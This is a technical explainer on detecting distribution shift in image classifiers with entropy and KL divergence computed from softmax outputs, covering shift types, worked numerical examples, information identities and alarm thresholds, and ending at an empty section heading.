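# Entropy and KL divergence as detectors of distribution shift in image classifiers

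## The problem and the two measures

An image classifier assigns each picture to one of K fixed classes. For each picture, it computes a softmax vector, a list of K positive numbers, one per class, that sum to 1. The class with the largest number is the predicted label, and that number is the confidence. For example, a classifier with three classes might return (0.90, 0.05, 0.05), which predicts the first class with a confidence of 0.90. Developers measure accuracy on labelled pictures before release, and the result holds for similar pictures. When incoming pictures differ systematically from those, a distribution shift (often called "drift") has occurred. The classifier still returns softmax vectors and gives no error message.

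Measuring the classifier's accuracy again would show whether it has fallen, but that takes correct labels, which a system in use rarely has. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) notes that in healthcare, labels are expensive and a model that predicts future events may have none at all. Monitoring therefore compares batches, or windows, of new unlabeled pictures with a reference set. The reference set is gathered under normal conditions, and the classifier's accuracy on it is known. In *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI* (2024), hospital staff collect the reference window shortly before deployment, and a detection window then slides along the stream of scans. The reference pictures should not come from the training set. *Uncertainty-Based Drift Detection*, a documentation page for the DataEval software library, warns that classifiers tend to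 be more confident on pictures they were trained on. Ordinary new pictures would therefore look uncertain by comparison.

Entropy and Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, both computed from softmax vectors, are common signals of distribution shift. Entropy measures how unsure the predictions are, and KL divergence measures how far they have moved from a reference. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a review of academic and practitioner writing, lists KL divergence among the distances for drift in data and labels, and entropy among the measures of uncertainty. Mishra (2026), in *RDumb++*, calls the two complementary.

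### Four ways the data can change

Let x be an image and y its correct label. The joint distribution of images and labels can be factored as p(x)p(y|x) or as p(y)p(x|y), and the standard definitions of distribution shift depend on which factor changes.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, but the distribution of labels given an input, p(y|x), does not. For example, fog on a traffic camera's lens makes the images grey and blurry, but the correct label for a truck is still "truck". *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images that then has to work at night.

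Label shift is a change in p(y) while p(x|y) stays fixed. For example, pneumonia might account for 5% of a clinic's chest X-rays in summer and 25% in winter, while the X-rays of pneumonia patients look the same in both seasons.

Concept shift alters p(y|x), the correct label for a given picture. For example, if a radiology department lowers the size at which a lung nodule counts as suspicious, a scan that was correctly labelled "normal" last month may now need the label "suspicious". *Self-Initiated Open World Learning for Autonomous AI Agents* (2021) uses the strict definition, in which the pictures do not change. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) also allows for cases in which they do, and ranks concept shift as the hardest kind of shift for any learned model because the change happens outside the learning procedure.

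Shifted data may also contain classes for which the classifier has no label. If a wildlife camera with labels for deer, fox and boar photographs a raccoon, the classifier still has to divide a total probability of 1 among those three labels. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) gives the example of monkeys shown to a classifier with only dog and cat classes. Terminology varies. That work uses the term "open-set label shift", as does *Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift* (2022), where the known classes may also change in frequency. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses "semantic shift". Others write "novelty" or "out-of-distribution", though the latter can also include covariate shift.

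Real changes rarely fit just one of these categories. In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz (2026) train classifiers on one collection of aerial photographs and monitor them on two others. They acknowledge that switching collections can combine several sources of variation.

### Entropy

The Shannon entropy of a softmax vector p is

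H(p) = −Σ p_k ln p_k

where the sum runs over the K classes. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. For (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) the first class contributes 0.90 × 0.105 = 0.095 and each of the others 0.05 × 2.996 = 0.150, which makes 0.394 nats. Entropy is lowest, at 0, when one class takes all the probability, and highest, at ln K, when all classes share it equally. With three classes the ceiling is 1.099. DataEval offers (0.95, 0.03, 0.02) as a confident prediction and (0.40, 0.35, 0.25) as an uncertain one; their entropies work out at 0.232 and 1.081, the second very close to the ceiling.

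A monitor needs one number for a whole batch, usually the mean entropy, which is the average of the entropies of the individual softmax vectors. This formula doesn't include reference data, so the monitor compares the batch with normal data afterwards. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) uses the change in mean entropy between a reference window and a recent window. DataEval compares the full distributions of entropies with a statistical test, such as the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative curves.

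Mean entropy is easy to confuse with dispersity, which is how evenly the predictions of a batch spread over the classes. If a three-class classifier assigns 100 pictures to each class, all with a confidence of 0.98, dispersity is at its maximum but mean entropy is only about 0.11 nats. If it assigned all 300 pictures to one class at the same confidence, dispersity would fall to its minimum and mean entropy would not change.

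### Kullback-Leibler divergence

The KL divergence of a distribution p from a reference r is

D(p ‖ r) = Σ p_k ln(p_k / r_k)

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. In the clinic example, the classes are healthy, pneumonia and other. The shares of predicted labels are (0.80, 0.05, 0.15) on normal data and (0.60, 0.25, 0.15) in a winter batch. The healthy class contributes 0.60 × ln 0.75 = −0.173, pneumonia contributes 0.25 × ln 5 = 0.402, and the third class contributes nothing because its share is unchanged. The total is 0.230 nats.

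Exchanging the two distributions gives a KL divergence of 0.150. KL divergence is asymmetric, which is one reason *A Self-Organizing Clustering System for Unsupervised Distribution Shift Detection* (2024) and other works say it is not a distance. A reported value is hard to interpret without knowing the direction, and even harder without knowing the reference distribution. At a second clinic where (0.60, 0.25, 0.15) is the usual distribution, the same winter batch would score zero.

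The KL formula divides by zero if a class has a reference share of zero and even one new picture is assigned to it. Ba (2026), in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, treats the divergence as undefined whenever a category is empty in either sample, and recommends the Jensen-Shannon divergence for small categories. This symmetric relative of KL compares each distribution with the average of the two and never exceeds ln 2. Averages of softmax vectors mostly avoid the problem because their entries are small but positive, whereas counts of predicted labels can be zero.

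### What papers call a KL detector

At least four different procedures go by this name.

The clinic example uses batch KL. The monitor computes the predicted class distribution of a batch, by averaging softmax vectors or counting predicted labels, and takes its KL divergence from a reference distribution, giving one number per batch. Ba's theory is the closest mathematical treatment, although it concerns any stream of items that fall into fixed categories, not classifiers in particular.

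Per-image KL compares the softmax vector of one picture with a reference distribution, which varies between papers. Mishra's reference represents the model's recent predictions. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) builds one template per class by averaging the softmax vectors of all validation pictures that receive that label, then scores a new picture by its KL divergence from the closest template. *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild* (2021) uses the uniform distribution, which gives every class the same probability. In one direction, KL from this reference equals ln K minus the entropy, where K is the number of classes. Ordinary pictures get concentrated predictions, which are far from uniform, so a high KL from the uniform distribution suggests a normal picture, whereas a high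 KL from Mishra's or Hendrycks's reference suggests distribution shift.

Averaging per-image KL over a batch also does not give the batch KL. Suppose the reference distribution is uniform over three classes and three images have the softmax vectors (0.90, 0.05, 0.05), (0.05, 0.90, 0.05) and (0.05, 0.05, 0.90). Each image has a KL of 0.704 nats, so the mean per-image KL is also 0.704 nats. But the average of the three vectors is uniform, so the batch KL is zero.

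A third procedure uses hidden activations, the values inside the network before the final layer, instead of the outputs. Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026), in *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, take the last such layer (2,048 values in ResNet-50, a widely used network), average it over reference pictures of one concept, and rescale the average to sum to 1. They then compute the KL divergence of each new picture's rescaled activations from this "blueprint". Turkish street scenes scored consistently higher against an Indian-road blueprint than new Indian scenes did, but standing cats were almost indistinguishable from sleeping cats when scored against a sleeping-cat blueprint. A variant in *A Self-Organizing Clustering System* projects the data into another space and compares each chunk with the previous one instead of with a fixed reference.

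The fourth is the KL divergence between two models' outputs on the same image. *Beyond Top-Class Agreement* (Schirmer, Zhang and Nalisnick, 2023) averages the two directions of the divergence to measure disagreement, so the second model replaces the reference data used elsewhere.

Results for one of these procedures do not carry over to another. The finding on Turkish roads, for example, concerns a difference in 2,048 activations, which the final layer may well discard when it computes the softmax vector. The experiment did not test whether batch KL would have changed.

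### From a score to an alarm

Each detector computes a score for a batch of images and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. The false alarm rate is the share of unshifted batches that trigger an alarm, and the detection rate is the share of shifted batches that do. A stricter threshold lowers both. Neither rate is enough to judge a detector by itself, since a detector that always raises an alarm has a detection rate of 100%.

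One simple way to choose the threshold is to score, for example, 1,000 batches drawn from the reference data and set the threshold just above the 950th lowest score. About 5% of normal batches will then raise a false alarm, which is more than one a day at one batch an hour. Mishra instead keeps a running mean and standard deviation of the score and declares drift when the score is more than k standard deviations from the mean. Of the three values of k he tried, 2.5 worked best. His rule also reacts to unusually low entropy, while DataEval describes an alarm only for a rise. Another option is to use a statistical test and raise an alarm when its result is significant. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) uses a significance level of 0.05 on samples of 10 to 10,000 images.

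Fixed cut-offs are popular in industry and hard to defend. A common rule of thumb for the Population Stability Index (PSI), the sum of the KL divergences in both directions, is that a value below 0.10 means little has changed and a value of 0.25 or more requires action. Ba objects that the false alarm rate of such cut-offs depends on the number of categories and the sample sizes. With ten classes and a reference set large enough to make its own sampling error negligible, the PSI times the number of pictures in the batch approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with nine degrees of freedom if nothing has changed. A cut-off of 0.10 then gives a false alarm on roughly 35% of batches of 100 pictures and on practically no batches of 1,000. With five categories and a reference sample no larger than the batch, Ba calculates that ignoring the reference's sampling error raises an intended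 false alarm rate of 5% to about 31%. These calculations assume counts of labels from independent pictures, and successive frames from one camera are not independent.

To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers use the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots detection rate against false alarm rate. Hendrycks and colleagues describe it as the probability that an anomalous example receives a higher score than an ordinary one. An uninformative detector has an AUROC of 0.5. FPR95 is the false alarm rate at the threshold that catches 95% of the anomalies. Almansour and Tonguz report both measures for single aerial photographs. Confidence alone reached an AUROC of 0.724, but its FPR95 was 0.830, so catching 95% of the anomalous pictures would mean raising a false alarm on 83% of the ordinary ones. Detection can be better on a batch, because a slight tendency in each picture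 adds up over many. For windows of 16, 32 or 64 pictures, Almansour and Tonguz report a detection rate instead.

### A shift is not yet a loss of accuracy

The operator of a classifier mostly wants to know whether it has become less accurate. The detectors above test for a shift in the data, which does not always coincide with a loss of accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues divided COIL-100, a collection of photographs of objects from all sides, by putting viewing angles from 0° to 175° in the reference half and the rest in the new half. Their test detected the shift, but the classifier's accuracy did not suffer. They also found that the original split of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, into training and test portions was not random, although everyone had assumed it was. The sixes in the training portion lean slightly to the right, while those in the test portion are more open and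 centred. This difference had a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ but did not harm the predictions.

Whether the alarm on COIL-100 was false depends on how a false alarm is defined. If the detector is meant to find any shift, the alarm was correct. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) counts a shift as harmful only when performance falls excessively below its level under normal conditions, and by that standard the alarm was false. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures* similarly criticizes shift detectors in general for raising alarms over changes that don't harm the model. False alarm rates under the two definitions are not comparable, even when both are reported as 5%.

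A measure that detects shift well can still be poor at estimating how much the shift harms accuracy. Schirmer and colleagues tested KL divergence between two models on both tasks, using artificially corrupted CIFAR-10 images. At the heaviest corruption, KL separated corrupted from clean images with an AUROC of 83.3%, compared with 79.5% for a simpler measure that records only whether the two models predict the same label. But the simpler measure was better at estimating the error rate: over all corruptions, its median estimate was off by 8.1%, compared with 19.6% for KL. Accuracy can also fall without a clear change in entropy. According to DataEval, entropy may miss a shift if the classifier remains confident in wrong predictions.

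## What each measure can and cannot detect in principle

Three identities link mean entropy and batch KL. They hold exactly for any batch and any classifier, so we can use them to work out, without running experiments, some of what each measure can detect.

For a batch of N images, let p_i be the softmax vector of image i and p_i(k) its entry for class k. Let m be the average of the N vectors, which is the predicted class distribution, and let r be the reference distribution. The worked examples ignore sampling error, which raises batch KL above zero even when there is no shift.

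### Three identities

Let u be the uniform distribution, so that u(k) = 1/K. The KL divergence of a softmax vector p from u is

D(p ‖ u) = Σ p(k) ln(K p(k)) = ln K + Σ p(k) ln p(k) = ln K − H(p)

The KL divergence of a prediction p from the uniform distribution over K classes equals log K − H(p), where H(p) is the entropy of p. This follows from splitting the logarithm and using the fact that the entries of p sum to 1. For p = (0.90, 0.05, 0.05), the divergence is 1.0986 − 0.3944 = 0.7042. Because the two measures differ only by a sign and a constant, tracking both gives no more information than tracking one.

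The KL divergence between a softmax vector p and the uniform distribution u duplicates entropy in only one direction, D(p ‖ u). The other direction, D(u ‖ p), depends heavily on the smallest entry of p. If p changes from (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) to (0.90, 0.099, 0.001), entropy falls slightly, from 0.394 to 0.331, but D(u ‖ p) more than doubles, from 0.934 to 2.010. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (Deng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) describes an accuracy estimator, MaNo, that uses the average KL divergence "between" the softmax vectors and the uniform distribution. That wording does not specify the direction, so the measure may or may not duplicate mean entropy.

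The next identity compares each image with its own batch. Expanding the logarithm in the KL formula gives

D(p_i ‖ m) = −H(p_i) − Σ p_i(k) ln m(k)

Now average both sides over the images. The first term on the right becomes minus the mean entropy. In the second, only p_i(k) varies from image to image, and its average is m(k), so the term becomes −Σ m(k) ln m(k), which is H(m). Rearranged:

H(m) = mean entropy + average of D(p_i ‖ m)

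The entropy of the batch average has two parts, the uncertainty of the individual predictions and how much they differ from each other. Briët and Harremoës (2008), in *Properties of Classical and Quantum Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, use the second part to define a Jensen-Shannon divergence for any number of distributions. *Nonextensive Generalizations of the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2008) notes that this divergence can be interpreted as either a difference between entropies or an expected KL divergence from the mean.

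Suppose someone draws one label at random from each softmax vector and encodes the labels as briefly as possible. If the receiver knows which image each label belongs to, the average code length is the mean entropy. If not, the whole batch needs a single code, and the best one has average length H(m). Briët and Harremoës call the difference the redundancy. A classifier that returns the same vector for every image has zero redundancy, since knowing the image does not shorten the code.

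The last identity brings in the reference distribution. With r in place of m, the same averaging step gives

average of D(p_i ‖ r) = −mean entropy − Σ m(k) ln r(k)

and the batch KL is

D(m ‖ r) = −H(m) − Σ m(k) ln r(k)

The sum involving r is the same in both lines. Subtracting one from the other removes it:

average per-image KL = batch KL + H(m) − mean entropy

Briët and Harremoës call this the compensation identity. *An information identity reveals the geometry of deviation events* (2026) states it for any measurable space, so it does not require a finite list of classes. The identity implies that the average per-image KL depends on the batch only through m and the mean entropy. A monitor that records both can calculate this average for any reference, but doing so adds no new information about the batch.

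### Why the order of averaging matters

Suppose a classifier with three classes assigns every image a probability of 0.90 for the predicted class and 0.05 for each of the other two. In the first batch, the three predicted labels are equally common. In the second, their shares are 80%, 10% and 10%. The average probability vector for the second batch has a first entry of 0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.73, and the other two entries are 0.135 each.

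| Quantity (nats) | Equal shares | 80/10/10 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean entropy | 0.394 | 0.394 |
| Entropy of the batch average | 1.099 | 0.770 |
| Batch KL from uniform | 0 | 0.328 |
| Average per-image KL from uniform | 0.704 | 0.704 |

Mean entropy does not change because no image has become harder or easier to classify. Batch KL rises because the batch average is no longer uniform. The average per-image KL uses the same reference as batch KL but does not change, because in the compensation identity the 0.328 rise in batch KL cancels the 0.328 fall in the entropy of the batch average.

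Batch KL averages the images' probability vectors before taking the logarithm, so an image that leans towards one class can offset an image that leans towards another. Per-image KL computes a divergence for each image before averaging, and these divergences cannot cancel because they are never negative. The average per-image KL is never smaller than the batch KL. *Strongly Convex Divergences* (Melbourne, 2020) proves this inequality for all f-divergences, including the total variation distance and the Jensen-Shannon divergence, so the order of averaging still matters if one of these replaces KL.

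Entropy has the same problem in the opposite direction, since the entropy of an average is at least the average of the entropies. A program that averages the softmax vectors before computing entropy measures dispersity, not mean entropy. In the example, its output would fall from 1.099 to 0.770. An operator who mistook this for mean entropy would conclude that the classifier had become more confident, although its confidence stayed at 0.90.

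When the reference is not uniform, the average per-image KL responds to a change in class shares, but it can rise or fall. Suppose the 80/10/10 batch is normal, so the reference is (0.73, 0.135, 0.135). On normal data, the batch KL is 0 and the average per-image KL is 0.376. If the shares become equal, the batch KL rises to 0.341 and the average per-image KL rises to 1.045. If the classifier instead gives every image the most common label, the batch KL rises to 0.089, but the average per-image KL falls to 0.089. An alarm triggered only by a rise in the average per-image KL would miss that shift. Lower confidence can also reduce this average, which affects detectors built on it, such as RDumb++.

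Counting predicted labels is the extreme case, because it amounts to replacing each softmax vector with a one-hot vector. Mean entropy is then zero whatever the classifier's confidence, and the average per-image KL exceeds the batch KL by the entropy of the predicted label shares. *An information identity reveals the geometry of deviation events* gives the same result for mixtures of distributions that do not overlap.

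### When only batch KL moves

Mean entropy cannot detect changes in the predicted labels if the confidence stays the same, and the 80/10/10 example is one of many such cases. Deng and colleagues describe this pattern as a model being consistently confident but predicting only a few of its classes. They say it often occurs under distribution shift, when the new images form large clusters that do not match the old classes. In the worst case, fog on a traffic camera leads the classifier to label every vehicle "truck" with a confidence of 0.90. Batch KL from a uniform reference is then 0.704, and mean entropy is still 0.394.

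Dispersity can stay fixed too. The entropy formula adds up the same terms whichever class each probability belongs to, so relabelling the classes has no effect on it. Suppose the predicted class distribution changes from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). Both have an entropy of 1.030. The KL divergence of the new distribution from the old is

0.2 ln(0.2/0.5) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.3) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.2) = −0.183 + 0 + 0.458 = 0.275

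If images of one class replace images of another and the classifier is equally confident on both, mean entropy stays the same, and only a class-by-class comparison of the predictions reveals the change.

This comparison needs a measured reference distribution. Both distributions have a KL of 0.069 from the uniform distribution, because KL from uniform is ln K minus the entropy and their entropies are equal. An operator who assumed a uniform reference, perhaps because the training set was balanced, would see no change in batch KL.

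The KL depends on how unequal the shares of the exchanged classes were. Exchanging two classes with predicted shares a and b gives a KL of (a − b) ln(a/b). For shares of 0.5 and 0.2, this is the 0.275 above. For 0.35 and 0.30, it is only 0.008, which is about what sampling error alone produces on average with three classes and 130 images.

### When only mean entropy moves

If the three classes stay equally common but confidence falls from 0.90 to 0.60, as slight blur might cause, the softmax vectors become (0.60, 0.20, 0.20), (0.20, 0.60, 0.20) and (0.20, 0.20, 0.60). Mean entropy rises from 0.394 to 0.950, not far from its maximum of 1.099. The average of the vectors is still uniform, so batch KL stays at 0.

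Batch KL stays at zero because the classes are balanced and confidence falls equally in each. If the class shares are instead 80%, 10% and 10%, a fall in confidence from 0.90 to 0.60 changes the average vector from (0.73, 0.135, 0.135) to (0.52, 0.24, 0.24), and batch KL from the old average is 0.100. Less confident predictions pull the average towards the uniform distribution, so batch KL rises above zero unless the average was already uniform.

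The monitor's designer can remove this effect by counting predicted labels instead of averaging softmax vectors. In the example, every image keeps its predicted label, so the counts stay at 80/10/10 and the batch KL computed from them is zero. Which version is better depends on whether the monitor also tracks mean entropy. Batch KL computed from averaged vectors responds to changes in both confidence and the mix of predicted labels, but the operator can't tell from it which occurred. Counts separate the two more cleanly, but a monitor that used only counts would miss a large fall in confidence until predicted labels started to change.

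### Mean entropy under label shift

Let s(y) be the share of class y, and h(y) the average entropy of the classifier's predictions on images that belong to class y. Grouping the images by class gives

mean entropy = Σ s(y) h(y)

Label shift changes each class's share of the data, s(y), but not the distribution of images within a class, so for a fixed classifier the mean entropy within each class, h(y), stays the same. If the shares become s′(y), overall mean entropy changes by Σ (s′(y) − s(y)) h(y). The changes in the shares add up to zero, so if h(y) is the same for every class, mean entropy does not change, however large the shift. Even if h(y) differs between classes, a rise in the share of one high-entropy class can cancel a fall in the share of another.

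Suppose the clinic from the previous section has true class shares of 80% healthy, 5% pneumonia and 15% other in summer, and 60%, 25% and 15% in winter. Let the average entropies be 0.20 for healthy patients, 0.60 for pneumonia and 0.40 for the rest. Mean entropy is then

0.80 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.60 + 0.15 × 0.40 = 0.250

in summer and 0.330 in winter. The rise of 0.080 is the share of patients that moved, 0.20, times the difference in difficulty between the two classes, 0.40. No label shift that moves 20% of the patients could raise mean entropy further at this clinic, because healthy and pneumonia are the easiest and the hardest class.

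If pneumonia were easy to recognise, with an average entropy of 0.10, the same outbreak would lower mean entropy from 0.225 to 0.205. A monitor that raises an alarm only when entropy rises would miss this fivefold increase in pneumonia. Whether that is a fault depends on whether the monitor is meant to detect any shift or only a loss of accuracy. Overall accuracy is also an average across classes, weighted by how common each class is, so the classifier may well be more accurate in winter.

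### Batch KL under label shift

*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) provides a stronger guarantee for batch KL. The result treats the classifier as a black box, using only its predictions.

The argument starts from a lemma. A prediction depends on the class only through the image, and under label shift the images within a class do not change. The share of pneumonia X-rays that the classifier labels "pneumonia" is therefore the same in winter as in summer. Write C(j, y) for the share of images of class y that receive label j. These numbers form a table, the confusion matrix, which developers can measure on labelled data before release. The predicted share of label j in any later batch is then

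Σ C(j, y) s(y)

where the sum runs over the true classes y. In other words, multiplying the true class shares by a fixed matrix gives the predicted ones.

Lipton and colleagues conclude that the true class shares have changed if and only if the predicted shares have, provided that the change is pure label shift, every class in the new data also occurs in the old, and the classifier's confusion matrix is invertible. Invertibility ensures that different class shares always give different predicted shares. Batch KL is zero exactly when the predicted shares match the reference, so under these conditions, and with enough data, every label shift makes it positive. The classifier doesn't need to be accurate or well calibrated. For example, a cat-and-dog classifier that always swapped the two labels would still have an invertible confusion matrix.

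Inverting the matrix also gives an estimate of the new class shares. Suppose a classifier with two classes flags 80% of pneumonia patients and 5% of everyone else. If it flags 12.5% of the patients in a new batch, the true pneumonia share is (0.125 − 0.05)/(0.80 − 0.05) = 10%. With two classes, the matrix is non-invertible when this denominator is zero, as it would be if the classifier flagged half of the patients in both groups. The flags would then contain no information about the share. If the classifier flags 52% of pneumonia patients and 50% of the others, the share is still hard to estimate, because a rise in pneumonia from 5% to 25% raises the flagged share by only 0.4 percentage points. Accordingly, the error bound that Lipton and colleagues prove for their estimates grows as the matrix gets closer to being non-invertible.

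With three or more classes, the condition can fail less obviously. For example, a classifier might grade patients as healthy, moderate or severe, with an average softmax vector of (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) for healthy patients, (0.475, 0.05, 0.475) for moderate ones and (0.05, 0.05, 0.90) for severe ones. The three averages differ, but the moderate one is exactly halfway between the other two. If the true shares change from 50/30/20 to 60/10/30, the moderate share falls by 20 percentage points and the healthy and severe shares each rise by 10, so the batch average stays the same and batch KL is zero.

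Mean entropy may detect this shift. If each moderate case gets the vector (0.475, 0.05, 0.475), its entropy is 0.857, compared with 0.394 for the other cases, and mean entropy falls by 0.093. But the same average vector could arise if the classifier confidently predicted half the moderate cases as healthy and half as severe. Their entropy would then be no higher than that of the other cases, and neither measure would change.

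Lipton and colleagues discuss a more ordinary failure, in which a class is so rare in the old data that the classifier never predicts it. The counts for that predicted label are then zero for every true class, so the matrix of counts is not invertible. They suggest averaging softmax vectors instead, and say the resulting matrix is invertible if the classifier gives each class more probability on its own images than on those of any other class.

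That condition is sufficient with two or three classes, but not with four. Suppose the average softmax vectors for images of classes A, B, C and D are (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2), (0.2, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2), (0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.3, 0.1, 0.3). Each label gets its highest average probability on images of its own class, yet the true shares 40/40/10/10 and 10/10/40/40 both give a batch average of (0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2). It is safer to check that the average probability on the correct class exceeds 0.5 for every class. Each diagonal entry of the matrix is then larger than the sum of the other entries in its column, which guarantees that the matrix is invertible. For label counts, the equivalent check is that the classifier correctly classifies more than half of the images in every class.

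A positive batch KL does not show that the shift was a label shift. Lipton and colleagues describe a pneumonia classifier that flags about 0.1% of patients for months, then 5% in January. The KL between those two predicted distributions is 0.148. The classifier has not changed, so the distribution of X-rays must have changed. The cause could be an outbreak, but a new scanner whose images resemble pneumonia would produce the same figures, and inverting the confusion matrix would then falsely indicate an epidemic. The paper suggests reweighting the old labelled images to match the estimated class shares and testing whether they now resemble the new ones. If they do not, label shift describes the change poorly.

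### An upper limit on batch KL

The data-processing inequality also sets an upper limit on batch KL. In *Effects of Distributional Biases on Gradient-Based Causal Discovery*, Schwabe, Lange and colleagues (2025) use it to prove that when one variable causes another through a fixed mechanism, a change in the cause's distribution produces no larger a change in the effect's distribution, measured in KL. The mechanism may be random, provided its probabilities stay the same.

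An image classifier fits this description, with the image as the cause and a label drawn at random from its softmax vector as the effect. Over a batch, the drawn labels follow the predicted class distribution. Batch KL is therefore at most the KL divergence between the new and old distributions of images. Under label shift, the true class can be the cause instead, so batch KL is also at most the KL divergence between the new and old class shares.

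Batch KL loses most of the signal from a change in class shares when the classifier separates the classes poorly. In the three-class example, moving the true shares from equal to 80/10/10 is a change of 0.460 nats. If every prediction is correct, batch KL is 0.328 nats when the confidence on every image is 0.90, but only 0.074 nats when it is 0.60.

A batch KL clearly above sampling error shows that the images have changed, but because of the ceiling, a value of zero does not show that they stayed the same. The first inference requires a fixed classifier, which always produces the same predicted class distribution from the same distribution of images. A classifier that updates itself in use can change its predicted class distribution with no change in the images.

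The size of a KL divergence also doesn't show how much a shift will reduce accuracy. In *Beyond the Loss Curve*, Khorasani, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained generative models whose probabilities can be computed exactly, one for each of three classes of animal faces (cats, dogs and wild animals). They used these to produce synthetic images, which they then shifted in controlled ways. When they changed the class shares from equal to unequal, ranging from 40/35/25 to 70/20/10, KL divergence ranged from 0.018 to 0.293 and accuracy stayed between 97.4% and 97.7%. They report a comparable KL for Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.15, but accuracy fell to about 77%. Across all their results, a linear fit to KL divergence explained only 4% of the variation in accuracy loss.

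These divergences compare distributions of images rather than predictions, so they are only upper bounds on batch KL. For the class changes, the KL between the class shares alone is 0.018 for the mildest shift and 0.297 for the strongest, almost identical to the reported bounds, as expected when the classes hardly overlap. For the noise, batch KL could lie anywhere from zero to the upper bound, depending on how evenly the misclassified animals spread over the three labels. The images are synthetic, and Khorasani and colleagues acknowledge that the findings apply to photographs only as far as the models capture their structure. Still, one pair of shifts with similar KL and very different accuracy is enough to rule out a universal KL threshold for harm.

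### Shifts that escape both measures

Suppose a farm's image classifier tells sheep from goats by the background, because its training photographs showed sheep on grass and goats on rock. The farmer then swaps the herds' pastures. The classifier labels the sheep "goat" and the goats "sheep", as confidently as before. If the two animals are equally common, the predicted class distribution stays at (0.5, 0.5) and mean entropy stays the same, but accuracy falls from nearly 100% to nearly zero. This is covariate shift, since the mix of images has changed but the correct label for any given image has not.

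The compensation identity implies that the average per-image KL is also unchanged, whatever the reference. Even a test on the complete set of softmax vectors would miss the exchange, because the exchange only reorders the vectors. The same holds for any permutation of predictions among equally common classes with equally confident predictions. If sheep made up 80% of the animals, the exchange would give a batch KL of 0.6 ln 4 = 0.832 from label counts, so unequal class frequencies make the exchange easier to detect.

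Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that any detector that reduces images to a few numbers can fail this way. Many different images produce the same output, so one can easily construct a shift that changes the images but not the outputs. They speculate that such shifts are exceedingly unlikely unless an adversary designs them. That seems reasonable when changes must cancel exactly over many classes. It is less reassuring when a classifier uses one unreliable feature to tell apart two classes of roughly equal size, because even an approximate exchange between them would be hard to distinguish from sampling error.

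Concept shift can change the correct labels while leaving the images unchanged. When a radiology department lowers the size at which a nodule counts as suspicious, the scans and their softmax vectors stay the same. Lipton and colleagues note that if the joint distribution of images and labels is unchanged, so is the distribution of images, and therefore so is the distribution of predictions. The converse does not hold, because in this example the joint distribution changes but the other two do not. No statistic of unlabeled images can detect the change, so the hospital needs either new labels or a note that the guideline has changed.

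Other shifts barely change the averages but are visible in the individual outputs. Suppose a batch contains equal numbers of pictures from three cameras, and every picture used to get a confidence of 0.90. Two cameras get better lenses and the third gathers dirt. Pictures from the first two now have a confidence of 0.98 and an entropy of 0.112, while those from the third have a confidence of 0.60 and an entropy of 0.950. Mean entropy only falls from 0.394 to 0.391, and with balanced classes batch KL stays at zero, even though a third of the pictures have become much harder to classify.

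The spread of the entropies would reveal this, because all of them used to equal 0.394, and now two thirds lie far below that value and one third far above it. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test that DataEval uses would find a gap of about two thirds between the cumulative curves. In one version of their detector, Rabanser and colleagues run that test separately on each of the K softmax entries and divide the significance level by K to limit false alarms. Their alternative, a chi-squared test on counts of predicted labels, would miss the dirty camera for the same reason batch KL does. Average confidence would fall from 0.90 to 0.853, so even that simple average does better than mean entropy in this case.

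### Expected responses by kind of shift

The response of entropy and batch KL to covariate shift or unseen classes depends on how the classifier treats images unlike those it was trained on, so it can't be derived from the formulas alone. For example, a classifier for a wildlife camera might be trained on deer, foxes and boar, which are equally common, and then receive a batch in which 20% of the images show raccoons. If it gives each raccoon class probabilities of (0.40, 0.35, 0.25), mean entropy rises from 0.394 to 0.532 and batch KL is only 0.001. If it instead labels every raccoon "fox" with a confidence of 0.90, mean entropy stays at 0.394 and batch KL is 0.028.

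The entries below apply when the reference distribution is measured on normal data, batch KL is computed from averaged softmax vectors, and batches are large enough to keep sampling error small.

| Kind of shift | Mean entropy | Batch KL |
|---|---|---|
| Label shift, classes equally difficult | No change | Rises if the confusion matrix is invertible |
| Label shift, classes differ in difficulty | Usually rises or falls with the share of difficult classes | Rises if the confusion matrix is invertible |
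| Covariate shift, confidence falls equally in balanced classes | Rises | No change |
| Covariate shift, confidence falls and classes are unbalanced | Rises | Usually rises |
| Covariate shift, confident predictions gather in a few classes | No change if confidence stays the same | Rises |
| Covariate shift, predictions exchanged among equally common classes with equal confidence | No change | No change |
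| Covariate shift, some images become clearer and others less clear | Can stay the same while the spread of entropies changes | No change if classes stay balanced |
| Concept shift, images unchanged | No change | No change |
| Unseen classes, probability divided among several labels | Rises | Small if the division resembles the reference |
| Unseen classes, confident predictions of one known label | Little or no change | Rises |

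## Tests on batches of deliberately shifted images

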